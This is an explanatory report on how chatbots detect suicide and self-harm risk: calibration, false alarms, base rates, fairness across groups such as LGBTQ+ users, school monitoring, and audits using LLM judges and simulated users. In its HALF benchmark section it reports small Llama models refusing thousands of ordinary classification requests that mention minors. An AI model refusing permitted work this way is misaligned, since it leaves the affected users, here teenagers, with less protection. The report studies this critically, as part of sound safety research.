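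AUC can't reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave AUC unchanged, but thresholds chosen for the original scores would no longer work. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) criticize research on suicide prediction for almost entirely overlooking calibration.

Developers can correct the scores by having people label a sample of real messages from each score range, then replacing each score with the share of genuine cases in its range. The same method works for a prompted language model that returns only a severity level. Low score ranges need a lot of labelling because 10,000 messages might contain only ten genuine cases. Developers also have to repeat the labelling when the model or its users change, and a single correction can be wrong for groups with different base rates.

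### The dispute over clinical risk tools

Doctors face the same problem when they use risk tools to decide which patients need more help. Spittal and colleagues pooled cohort studies and found that algorithms for predicting suicide had a sensitivity of 45%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 6%. Precision was 17% for predicting hospital-treated self-harm. The algorithms did no better than traditional risk questionnaires.

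Even people who show strong warning signs have a low absolute risk of suicide. The review *Suicide risk assessment* describes a study of more than 80,000 people. About 10 in 3,000 of those who reported suicidal thoughts almost every day died by suicide during the study, compared with 1 in 3,000 of those who reported none.

*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* shows how different thresholds change a single model's results. The researchers used health records to predict suicidal behaviour among 7,560 patients, 52 of whom later showed it.

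| Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 51 | 75 | 1.3% |
| 95% | 12 | 40 | 375 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 19 | 33 | 751 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 33 | 19 | 1,502 | 2.1% |
| 48% | 47 | 5 | 3,914 | 1.2% |

To find 47 of the 52 cases, the model had to flag more than half of all the patients. The strictest threshold missed almost every case, and precision fell. The drop in precision depends on a single correct flag, so it could easily be chance, but it shows that a higher threshold doesn't guarantee better flags.

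Spittal and colleagues object to using such scores to ration treatment because a high threshold excludes most people who will later harm themselves, while many of those selected for intensive treatment won't. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm get a needs assessment and effective follow-up, whatever their score.

In 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel replied to critics of risk tools, arguing that whether a tool's precision is too low depends on what the tool is for. They accept that most flags can be wrong if a high score does no harm and leads to something generally useful. They also prefer to give doctors a probability rather than a "high risk" label, so that a doctor can require a higher probability before admitting a patient who has strong support at home. Fazel helped develop a suicide risk calculator of this kind, so he has a stake in the argument.

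The best support for their position is an economic simulation by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. They compared two ways of helping patients flagged by a hypothetical model with 95% specificity. Follow-up contact, mainly phone calls, cost $96 per patient and reduced suicide attempts by 17%. It was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, which is a precision of 0.8%. Cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 per patient and required a precision of 1.7%. That is only about twice the precision for eleven times the cost, because therapy prevented far more attempts.

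The simulation counted appointments, treatment and patients' time as the costs of a false alarm. It assigned no cost to stigma, fear or lost trust, which matter more when a flag reaches a parent than when it leads to a phone call from a nurse. The minimum sensitivity required for the phone calls was also uncertain, estimated at 17% with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 37%.

The two sides agree that precision is low but disagree about whether a score should determine who gets help. A chatbot can avoid part of this dispute by responding kindly to everyone who writes about distress and asking what they mean, without waiting for a flag. The threshold then matters mainly for responses that are too expensive or intrusive to give to everyone.

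The percentages from medicine don't apply to chatbots, but the rule of weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed cases does. That rule supports a low threshold much more strongly for a mild response than for a drastic one.

### When false alarms change how people respond

The cost rule treats each flag as a separate decision, but false alarms can make the next correct alarm less useful. Staff who get too many false alarms begin to dismiss or overlook alarms, which doctors call alarm fatigue.

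False alarms can overwhelm reviewers, as an audit of the mental-health app Ash shows. Stamatis and colleagues ran an LLM judge four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. Psychologists reviewed a conversation if any run found possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury that Ash's classifier had missed. They read 276 conversations and confirmed 45 (16%). That was more work than they could sustain, so for another 10,000 conversations from December, the team required three of the four runs to agree. The psychologists then read only 68 conversations and confirmed 35 (51%).

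The stricter rule seems to have done little harm. Among the 318 September conversations that only one or two runs had flagged, the researchers found no user at risk who had gone without crisis resources. These conversations came from a mental-health app, though, and a general chatbot has far more harmless traffic for each genuine case.

With a fixed number of reviewers, lowering the threshold can make them find fewer people at risk. Suppose they can read 1,000 flags from the million-message example. If both stages are used and their errors are independent, they could read all 651 flags and find 451 genuine cases. With the first stage alone, 1,000 flags picked at random from the 10,470 would include only about 45 genuine cases. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would reduce the loss, but only if genuine cases score near the top.

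It is less clear whether unnecessary banners teach users to ignore help. Ajmani and colleagues cite research suggesting that helplines reduce callers' immediate risk, but that few people call when a number appears without context. This is a reason to doubt how much banners help, but it doesn't show that earlier false alarms are why few people call.

After a second flag, a chatbot can ask about the user's safety or what is keeping them from getting help, instead of only repeating the same advice. When Nepal and colleagues had simulated users refuse outside help up to ten times, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of those replies. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, but asked about safety every time. Of all the replies that urged users to seek help after a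 refusal, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to get help. Asking what is in the way would at least give a user who had ignored three banners something new to respond to.

The evidence that false alarms discourage disclosure comes mostly from personal accounts and clinical judgment. Krishnan and colleagues argue that an excessive response can deter people from seeking help again, by leading to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation or taking away a place where they felt safe to talk. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) reports that some users experience scripted refusals and referrals as rejection. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one participant found the American crisis line 988 of limited use because it had checked their location, which felt like an invasion of privacy. The same participant objected that generic advice to take a walk outside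 ignored the realities of disabled users.

Some of these people were in real distress, so a more precise detector wouldn't have solved their problem. None of these works measured how many users stop disclosing suicidal thoughts after a false alarm, which leaves a large gap in any estimate of the harm false alarms do. If a false alarm were ten times as harmful as the illustrative table assumes, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 1% for a banner and from 10% to 53% for alerting a friend or parent.

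## Why people from some groups are flagged more often

Suppose a classmate of the student sends the chatbot the same words, "I just want it all to stop," after mentioning earlier in the chat that she is a lesbian. LGBTQ+ teenagers have a higher average rate of suicidal thoughts than other teenagers. A detector might be designed to give her message a higher score for that reason, or it might do so by accident because the word "lesbian" was common in its training examples of risk. Either way, the product would be more likely to alert her parents than the student's, even though she said nothing more alarming than the student did.

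### Risk factors and warning signs

A risk factor is a characteristic statistically associated with a higher rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour across a population, such as being a lesbian. A warning sign is something a particular person says or does that suggests danger now, such as writing "I don't want to wake up tomorrow".

Rates of suicidal thoughts and self-harm can differ widely between groups. In the Maine Department of Health and Human Services' *2025 Maine Integrated Youth Health Survey Data* (2026), 29% of LGBTQ+ high school students had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 9% of other students. The figures were 13% and 4% for suicide attempts, and 40% and 12% for non-suicidal self-injury.

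Recent national comparisons between demographic groups are harder to find. According to the CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), fewer American high school students seriously considered or attempted suicide in 2025 than in 2023, but the report includes only selected differences between groups. Education Week's *CDC's Latest Youth Behavior Report Offers a Narrower Look at Teen Health* points out that earlier editions gave these differences much more space.

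Even with a threefold gap, 71% of the LGBTQ+ students in Maine had not seriously considered suicide in the past year. The survey's percentages imply that about a fifth of all the students were LGBTQ+, so roughly half of those who had considered suicide were not LGBTQ+. A detector that relied on identity would wrongly flag most LGBTQ+ students and miss about half of the students who had considered suicide.

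Suicide attempt rates also vary widely among LGBTQ+ young people. In the Trevor Project's *2025 U.S. National Survey* (2026), 36% of the LGBTQ+ respondents, who were aged 13 to 24, had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 10% had attempted it. The attempt rate was 6% among those living in very accepting communities and 18% among those in very unaccepting ones. It was 5% among those who had not been bullied and 16% among those who had. These gaps are about as large as the one between LGBTQ+ and other students in Maine.

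The Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ+ young people, attributes their higher suicide risk to mistreatment and stigma rather than to their identity. Its survey can't prove this, because it recorded experiences and suicide attempts at the same time and recruited people through advertisements, influencers and LGBTQ+ organisations rather than at random. But if a student writes that her classmates bully her every day, that message is better evidence of her own risk than the average for her group.

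### The same message with two base rates

Suppose the base rate of genuine risk is 0.1% for the student and 0.3% for the classmate. These rates are invented, but the ratio between them matches the threefold gap in Maine. Suppose also that "I just want it all to stop" is 50 times as likely to come from someone at risk as from someone who isn't. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives:

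student: (1/999) × 50 = 50/999, a probability of 4.8%

classmate: (3/997) × 50 = 150/997, a probability of 13.1%

With a threshold of 10%, the detector flags only the classmate. The words are the same, so the whole difference comes from the group.

This is much less likely to happen with an explicit statement. If people at risk are 5,000 times as likely to write a message as people who aren't, the probability of risk is 83% for the student and 94% for the classmate, and the detector flags both.

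| | Student | Classmate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| After the ambiguous message (ratio 50) | 4.8% | 13.1% |
| After an explicit statement (ratio 5,000) | 83% | 94% |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | 111 | 37 |

A person's group therefore changes the outcome only for messages with a likelihood ratio between 37 and 111. Neither person is flagged below that range, and both are flagged above it. A detector that used group rates would treat people from different groups differently mainly where its classifications are least certain.

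The calculation assumes that the message is equally strong evidence in both groups, which may be false. If the classmate's friends often say "I just want it all to stop" about homework, the message has a lower likelihood ratio for her. Rahman and colleagues found that the phrases that best predicted suicide in death records differed by race, so a developer can't use the same ratio for every group and change only the base rate.

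### Equal precision and unequal false alarms

When rates of self-harm and suicide risk differ between groups, a company that tries to be fair by requiring its detector to perform equally well for every group on some measures will make it perform unequally on others.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have base rates of 1% and 3%. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 50% in both groups.

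| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine cases | 100 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 270 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 90 | 270 |
| People without risk | 9,900 | 9,700 |
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Someone who is not at risk is about three times as likely to get a false flag in the group with the higher base rate. The developers could have tested every word for prejudice and the result would be the same. Rearranging the formula for precision shows why. With base rate p:

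false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

If precision and sensitivity are the same in both groups, the group with the higher prevalence (p) has the higher false positive rate. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which concerned risk scores in American criminal courts.

The company could instead hold the false positive rate at 0.9% in both groups. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, the group with the higher base rate would have 88 false alarms and its precision would rise to 75%, so a quarter of its flags would be wrong, compared with half in the other group. To make both precision and the false positive rate equal across the groups, the company would have to lower sensitivity in the higher-rate group from 90% to 29%, and the detector would miss 212 of that group's 300 genuine cases instead of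 30.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that risk scores can meet three requirements at once only if genuine cases are equally common in every group or the scores predict perfectly. The requirements are that scores are calibrated within each group, that genuine cases have the same average score in every group, and that everyone else also has the same average score across groups.

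The best choice depends on what a flag does. Equal sensitivity seems most important for a banner, and equal false positive rates for an alert to parents. Base rates don't explain every gap, though. In the example they explain a ratio of about three, so if an audit found a ratio of ten at the same sensitivity and precision, there would be a mistake in the measurements.

In practice, precision often differs between groups too. If the higher-rate group has both a higher false positive rate and lower precision, the detector is flagging its members more than their risk justifies at that sensitivity.

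### Whether to use a person's group

The case for using group information is that it makes the probabilities more accurate. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users belong to the group with a base rate of 0.3% and the rest have a base rate of 0.1%. The average base rate is 0.14%, so a detector that ignored the group would give both messages a probability of about 6.6%. That is too high for the student and too low for the classmate. If the classmate is in danger, the detector has missed her because its developers chose not to use information they had.

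One objection is that the detector can only pick up mentions of a group, not membership in it. The base rate for lesbian teenagers includes those who have told nobody. A girl who casually mentions her girlfriend to a chatbot may be happier about her identity than average, or she may have nobody else to tell. The base rate for girls like her could be above or below 0.3%, and we can't tell which from the survey figures.

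The benefit of group information is also small for mild responses. Under the illustrative values used to compare thresholds, a probability of 4.8% already justifies a banner and a human review, so both teenagers would get them even if their group were unknown. The group matters only for the alert to a parent, which had a threshold of 10%.

That is also where a mistake could do the classmate the most harm. The costs assumed that a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, but her parents may not know that she is a lesbian, and an alert could lead them to find out. If an unnecessary alert did her three times as much harm, its cost would be 1,500 units instead of 500:

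threshold = 1,500 / (1,500 + 4,500) = 25%

Her 13.1% is well below this. The threefold increase in harm from a false alarm cancels the threefold increase in the odds of risk, so the same message would lead to the same decision for both teenagers.

People may also stop disclosing their identity if doing so makes an alert more likely. The Trevor Project found that, among LGBTQ+ young people who wanted mental health care but couldn't get it, 29% feared that someone would call the police or hospitalise them against their will, and a third didn't want to have to get a parent's permission. These answers concern health care rather than chatbots, but a product that alerted parents more readily about LGBTQ+ users would give those users the same reasons to stay silent.

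On balance, group rates are a good reason to offer suitable helplines and to test a detector carefully on the group's messages, but not to alert someone's parents. The chatbot can ask the classmate what she means, and a clear answer would change the odds that she is at risk far more than her identity does.

### When identity words raise the score

A detector can over-flag a group even if nobody intended it to use group information. Suppose the word "trans" appears in 4% of the risk examples in its training data but only 0.5% of the safe ones. That could easily happen if the risk examples came from a suicide forum, where people write about rejection, and the safe ones from unrelated forums. In a simple classifier, the word would then multiply the estimated odds of risk by about eight.

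If the detector would otherwise give a message a 2% probability of risk, mentioning being trans would raise it to about 14%. Even if trans users really had three times the odds of risk, the correct figure would be only about 6%. The detector would have learned patterns specific to the forums as well as a real difference in risk.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) measured how often five moderation systems wrongly flagged identity-related text. The systems were OpenAI's moderation API, Llama Guard, Google's moderation service, Jigsaw's Perspective, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. The researchers ran more than 560,000 texts through each system, including online comments, tweets and summaries of films and television episodes. The texts were tagged if they related to any of nine groups: women,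 men, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disabled people.

For systems that return a yes-or-no flag, the researchers compared each group's false positive rate with the rate for the whole dataset:

false-positive ratio = group's false positive rate / overall false positive rate

A ratio of 1 means a system wrongly flags the group's texts as often as texts in general, and 2 means twice as often. For systems that return scores, the researchers compared median scores in a similar way.

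Every system had a ratio above 1 for at least one group, often between 2 and 3. The worst-affected groups were not always marginalised ones. On the online comments and tweets, the highest ratio for OpenAI's flags was 2.19, for non-Christian text. On the film and television summaries and OpenAI's own test data, the highest was 5.05, for text about men. Perspective, whose developer Jigsaw had worked on this problem for years, did best, with no ratio above 1.58.

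The systems tended to flag LGBT and straight text as sexual, non-Christian text as hateful and disability-related text as self-harm. The last pattern matters most for a detection layer, because a disabled user who asked an ordinary question about living with a condition might get a helpline number in reply.

After accounting for the other identity tags, text length and type of data, the odds that OpenAI's API would wrongly flag disability-related text were about 14% lower than for text without that tag. For LGBT text, the odds were about 67% higher. The lower odds for disability are compatible with the association between disability and self-harm, because that association concerns which category the API chooses, not how often it flags a text. A company that audited only the total number of flags would miss the association.

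Some of the self-harm flags may have been correct. Most of the texts came from datasets labeled for toxicity or hate. A comment in which a disabled person describes suicidal thoughts isn't toxic, so a self-harm flag on it would count as an error. The texts also weren't chatbot conversations, and these systems mainly detect harmful content. The results are good evidence that identity affects moderation scores, but they can't show how often a chatbot wrongly treats disabled users as suicidal.

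### The same post with a different identity

A researcher can isolate the effect of identity by keeping everything else in a message the same. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from *Risk and Refusal*, used this method to study replies from six language models. It drew on 1,154 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 153 about distress that didn't mention suicide or death. None of the posts mentioned the writer's identity.

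The researchers then added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm gay" or "I'm an immigrant." They used nine marginalised identities and four majority ones (straight, cisgender, White and Christian). Two more versions said the writer was a student or a teacher, to check whether any personal detail would change the reply, and one version had no added sentence.

On the posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, each model recognised the risk and gave crisis resources at nearly the same rates for marginalised and majority identities, with differences of less than two percentage points. The differences between models were much larger. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about 50% of its replies, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 96% to 98%.

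This is reassuring, but the test was unlikely to find the kind of unfairness in the example of the two teenagers. The researchers kept only posts in which a screening model had detected suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so the evidence of risk was usually strong. Identity has the most influence on messages near the threshold for flagging, such as "I just want it all to stop."

The models did explain people's distress differently depending on their identity. On one set of posts, Gemini's replies presented a marginalised identity as a cause of the distress 8.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a majority identity. The figure for immigrants was 34%. In one pair of replies, the reply to a White writer cited "financial worries" and the reply to an immigrant writer cited "immigration status," although the post had mentioned rent but not immigration.

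Across all six models, this happened more often on the posts about ordinary distress (5.8% of replies to marginalised identities) than on the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts (1.9%), possibly because the model has to infer more when a post is ambiguous. If a detection layer made the same assumption, it could treat an immigrant's complaint about rent as a sign of deeper trouble. The study examined replies, not risk scores, so it doesn't show that any detector does this.

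The models attributed distress to identity most often when the writer was an immigrant, but fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants included a resource for their community. Between 15% and 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers included one for theirs, such as the Trevor Project.

#### A benchmark with a misleading label

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of fairness in eight language models, also added demographic details to otherwise unchanged texts. Its "suicide risk detection" test uses SAD, a dataset made for recognising everyday stressors in text-message conversations. The results therefore show how well models classify stress and can't be used as error rates for suicide detection.

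Llama 3B and Llama 8B both had a macro F1 of around 60 without any demographic details, but each lost about 35 points when the text said that the writer was a minor. This problem could affect a detector. Adding a gender, ethnicity or age lowered the macro F1 of the commercial models by at most about two points.

Most of this loss came from refusals. Across all versions of the test, the 3B model refused more than 6,200 times and the 8B model more than 9,900 times. A refusal produces no flag, so safety training that makes a model reluctant to discuss minors could leave teenagers less protected than adults. The 8B model also lost more points when the writer was Arab (16.6) than when the writer was Western (11.0). These are small models from 2024, and a company could avoid much of the problem by sending every refusal to a different model.

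### What school monitoring shows about the consequences

American schools have used automated monitoring for years, and their records show what can happen after an alert. Gaggle, a program used by around 1,500 school districts, scans students' accounts and devices and alerts school officials to violence, bullying and nudity as well as self-harm. Because the alerts cover more than self-harm and the records below don't come from chatbots, they can't be used to calculate error rates for a chatbot's detection system.

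*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of alerts that Gaggle sent to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. The district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One former student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health." School officials say the program has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

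In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of the hospitalised students may have been in serious danger, but without knowing how many, nobody can say whether the alerts did more good than harm.

An alert can out an LGBTQ+ student. The Independent's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes records from Vancouver, Washington, that may have outed at least six students to school staff. The students had written that they were gay or transgender, or had described gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to their family. The school board later stopped using Gaggle.

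These records show that the same alert can do more harm to one student than to another. Even if a chatbot had the same false positive rate for the student and the classmate, an alert to parents would still be riskier for her. None of the records compares alert rates by group, so they aren't evidence that Gaggle flagged LGBTQ+ students more often.

The Independent also notes that no independent study has found that this kind of monitoring measurably lowers student suicide rates. That makes the harms hard to justify by pointing to lives saved, although it doesn't mean there was no benefit.

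### Reducing false flags without missing more people

#### Paired examples

The easiest check is to score pairs of messages that differ only in the words describing identity. If the two scores differ, those words must be the reason. Developers need no information about real users to do this. The pairs should include many ambiguous messages, because a detector will flag explicit ones in either version.

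If developers add "I'm trans" to 1,000 ambiguous messages, and 40 rise above the threshold while five fall below it, the sentence has added a net 35 flags. They would also need to test neutral sentences such as "I'm a teacher," as Goel and colleagues did, in case any personal detail raises the score.

A detector can pass this test and still over-flag trans people. Users reveal their identity through mentions of names, partners and events as well as plain statements, and they may write about distress differently from the people in the training data. Paired tests show whether a detector reacts directly to identity words, but developers need real messages from trans users to find other causes of over-flagging.

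#### Harmless examples in training

If identity words appear mostly in the risk examples, developers can add harmless messages that contain those words. These might include a question about a wheelchair, a story about a first girlfriend or an essay on gay rights. In the earlier example, enough harmless messages that mention being trans would stop the classifier from multiplying the odds by eight.

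OpenAI tried something similar with its moderation API, training it on short phrases with different identity words inserted. When Proebsting and colleagues tested the API on such phrases, its false-positive ratio was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, including disabled people, but 3.59 for LGBT phrases and 1.83 for straight ones. The researchers had no version of the API without this training for comparison, so the low ratios may have other causes too. The test phrases also resembled those used in training, and the API still over-flagged several of the same groups in longer, natural text.

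Developers also need real risk cases from each group. If they added only cheerful messages from trans people, the classifier could learn to treat "trans" as a sign of safety and then miss trans people in crisis.

Developers using a prompted model could instruct it to score what people say about their own thoughts and circumstances, and never to treat identity alone as evidence. Goel and colleagues provide indirect support for this. They worked with a clinician on a more detailed prompt for the models' replies, which cut the share that blamed a marginalised identity to below 1%, while 93% to 100% of replies included crisis resources. The models also engaged less with identity in general, so an instruction like this could reduce helpful referrals to community services.

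#### Auditing each group

A company can compare false positive rates and sensitivities between groups only if it knows who belongs to each group, and most companies don't. Guessing people's groups from their conversations would create a record that could out somebody. In Vancouver, the school district accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, and the linked screenshots had no password protection.

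Volunteers are a safer source of identity data for an audit, as they are of training examples. Independent researchers could hold the data and give the company only the totals. But people who have told nobody about their identity are the least likely to volunteer, and an alert could harm them most.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cases. If an audit included 1,000 people without risk from each group, false positive rates of 0.9% and 2.8% would produce about 9 and 28 false flags, enough to reveal a difference. Measuring sensitivity requires people who are at risk, and a sample of 1,000 would include only about 30 of them at a base rate of 3%, or one or two at OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%.

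Because of this imbalance, a company trying to be fair could reduce false flags among LGBTQ+ users and announce that the gap had closed, without knowing how many more LGBTQ+ users in crisis it was now missing.

#### Separate thresholds

A company could equalise false positive rates directly by setting a different threshold for each group. In the example of 10,000 people with a base rate of 3%, a higher threshold could lower the false positive rate from 2.8% to 0.9% and prevent 182 false alarms. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70% as a result, the detector would miss another 60 genuine cases in the group that the change was meant to help.

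For a helpline banner, that would be a terrible exchange. For alerts to parents, the illustrative costs give a closer result:

harm avoided = 182 × 500 = 91,000 units

harm added = 60 × 4,500 = 270,000 units

The higher threshold still does more harm than good. If each false alarm did three times as much harm in this group, the two would be almost equal, at 273,000 and 270,000 units. The decision therefore depends on how dangerous a mistaken alert is for these users and whether a correct alert would bring them support or conflict with their family.

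Separate thresholds also require knowing each user's group before deciding whether to flag a message, and two people could get different responses to the same words. Keeping one threshold and changing the response would usually be better. For example, the product could ask a teenager whether it is safe to contact a parent and offer another trusted adult if it isn't. That would protect the classmate without requiring her to say she is a lesbian, and would also help a straight teenager whose parents are violent.

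## How missed cases and false alarms are measured

If a detector wrongly flags the student's "I just want it all to stop," a reviewer can open the conversation and see that the subject was exams. But if the student was in danger and the message scored below the threshold, the detector doesn't flag it, so no banner appears and the conversation doesn't enter the review queue. A company that reads only flagged conversations can therefore calculate the detector's precision but not its sensitivity.

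To find missed cases, reviewers have to search the conversations the detector did not flag. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many were missed, but it takes a lot of reading. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so reviewers would have to check about 670 users to find one. A second detector can search instead, so that people read only what it flags. This finds many more cases per hour of reading, but reviewers won't see any case that both detectors miss.

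### An audit of real conversations

Caitlin Stamatis and colleagues used both methods in their audit of the mental-health app Ash. Four of the six authors, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes the app. The 20,000 conversations came from users who had agreed to share data for research. Psychologists read the conversations that the LLM judge had flagged in its four runs but Ash's own classifier had not.

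| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Confirmed as missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The judge's total was higher in September partly because a single positive run was enough then.

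The classifier's sensitivity on the known cases was at most:

456 / (456 + 80) ≈ 85%

This is an upper limit because the psychologists didn't review the 456 conversations that the judge and the classifier had both flagged. If a quarter of those were false alarms, the figure would fall to 81%. The calculation also leaves out every conversation that the judge didn't flag.

The classifier is only one of Ash's two safeguards. In 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, the chatbot itself gave the user crisis resources. In one transcript, the user's meaning depended on something they had explained earlier, and the chatbot recognised the risk but the classifier did not.

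The three remaining cases all involved NSSI. One user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session. Another promised to contact somebody, and Ash recommended a crisis line two sessions later. The third had an urge to self-harm, and Ash talked them through it without mentioning any resources, though it had mentioned some a week earlier and did again three days later. That user left feedback saying the urge had passed. Stamatis and colleagues count all three as failures, as a fixed rule requires, but the conversation may have helped the last user more than another phone number would have.

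The paper gives the overall failure rate as 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. The 800 include 264 conversations in which psychologists found no risk, so there was nothing to miss. Without them, the rate is 3 of 536, or 0.56%. Both rates are low, but they exclude any risky conversations the judge didn't flag.

### Six cases in 600 conversations

To check the judge, psychologists also read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found six with suicidal ideation or NSSI. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so its precision was 54.5% (6 of 11) and its specificity was 99.2%. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six cases.

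Catching six out of six cases gives a measured sensitivity of 100%, but a much worse judge could have done it by luck. If the judge's true sensitivity is s, its chance of catching all six independent cases is s⁶. With a sensitivity of 54.1%, that chance is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The interval therefore runs from 54.1% to 100%, which includes the sensitivity of a judge that misses almost half of all cases.

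For results with no failures at all, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3 / n

Everyone at risk in the sample of 600 conversations received crisis resources, so Stamatis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that people at risk go without them in fewer than 3/600, or 0.5%, of conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved any risk, so a system that failed in 0.5% of all conversations would fail about half of the people who needed help.

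To show that a system misses fewer than 5% of genuine cases, an audit would need about 60 genuine cases, all of them caught by the system. Finding that many would mean reading 6,000 random conversations at the rate in Ash's sample, or checking a week of conversations from 40,000 users at OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.

The random sample also casts doubt on the 85% figure for the classifier. If 1% of conversations involve risk, the 20,000 should contain about 200 genuine cases. The psychologists confirmed that the classifier missed 80, so it would have caught at most 120 of the 200, or 60%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share could be as high as 2.2%. Even then, there would be about 430 genuine cases, and the classifier would have caught at most 81% of them. So some of the 456 shared flags were probably false alarms.

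The researchers use the judge's sensitivity to estimate how many failures the audit overlooked. Dividing the three known failures by 54.1% gives about 5.5 in 20,000 conversations. This assumes the judge detects the system's failures as reliably as other cases. But a message too indirect for both the classifier and the chatbot to catch is likely to be hard for another language model, so the true number could be higher.

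### How far to trust an LLM judge

Most chatbot tests now rely on LLM judges, because clinicians can't read tens of thousands of conversations. VERA-MH is an open-source safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health, and its developers checked the judges against clinicians.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* used language models to play ten fictional users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on how well the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user towards human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each of these as "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm", or marked it as not relevant.

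The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, acting as judge, had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view. The higher figure doesn't make it a better rater than a clinician, because a majority view evens out differences between individual raters. Adding GPT-4o to the clinicians as one more rater lowered alpha only slightly, to 0.76.

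A model can agree with clinicians on most items and still make the errors that matter most. The four models tried as judges gave the "high potential for harm" rating to between 77% and 85% of the items that most clinicians had rated that way, so they missed roughly one in five. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard because they disagreed with each other, most often over whether an item was "best practice" or "high potential for harm", which are opposite ends of the scale.

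Running one judge several times doesn't solve this. Each model was almost perfectly consistent across five runs, with alphas from 0.92 to 0.98, while alphas between pairs of different models were 0.73 to 0.87. Repetition removes some random variation, but a judge that misclassifies a kind of message will probably do so every time. The Ash audit's four runs were therefore far from independent, and judges from different companies would have provided a stronger check.

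#### Simulated users

A big advantage of a simulated test over an audit is that its designers know how much risk they wrote into each user. But the model playing the user may not follow the script. In VERA-MH, clinicians' ratings of risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and most of the mismatched conversations seemed less risky than planned. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the intended level only 37% of the time.

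The second problem is more serious for measuring missed cases. Guarded users are the hardest to detect, so the chatbot's test is easier if the model makes them more open than intended. Mismatches went in both directions, so the scores aren't necessarily too high, but they aren't a reliable measure of how performance changes as people become more guarded.

Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users, giving a median of 4 out of 5 for their overall presentation and 3 for how they communicated. Some clinicians said the users repeated themselves, and the developers have since changed the simulation to reduce this. None of the ten users was under 18, so a company couldn't use these results to claim that its chatbot is safe for teenagers.

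### Scores from Anthropic and OpenAI

Besides testing whether its models can recover in real conversations that older models handled badly, Anthropic tests them on single messages about suicide and self-harm and in longer simulated conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives newer results for the single messages and the simulated conversations:

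| Model | One message, API | One message, Claude.ai | Long conversation, API | Long conversation, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

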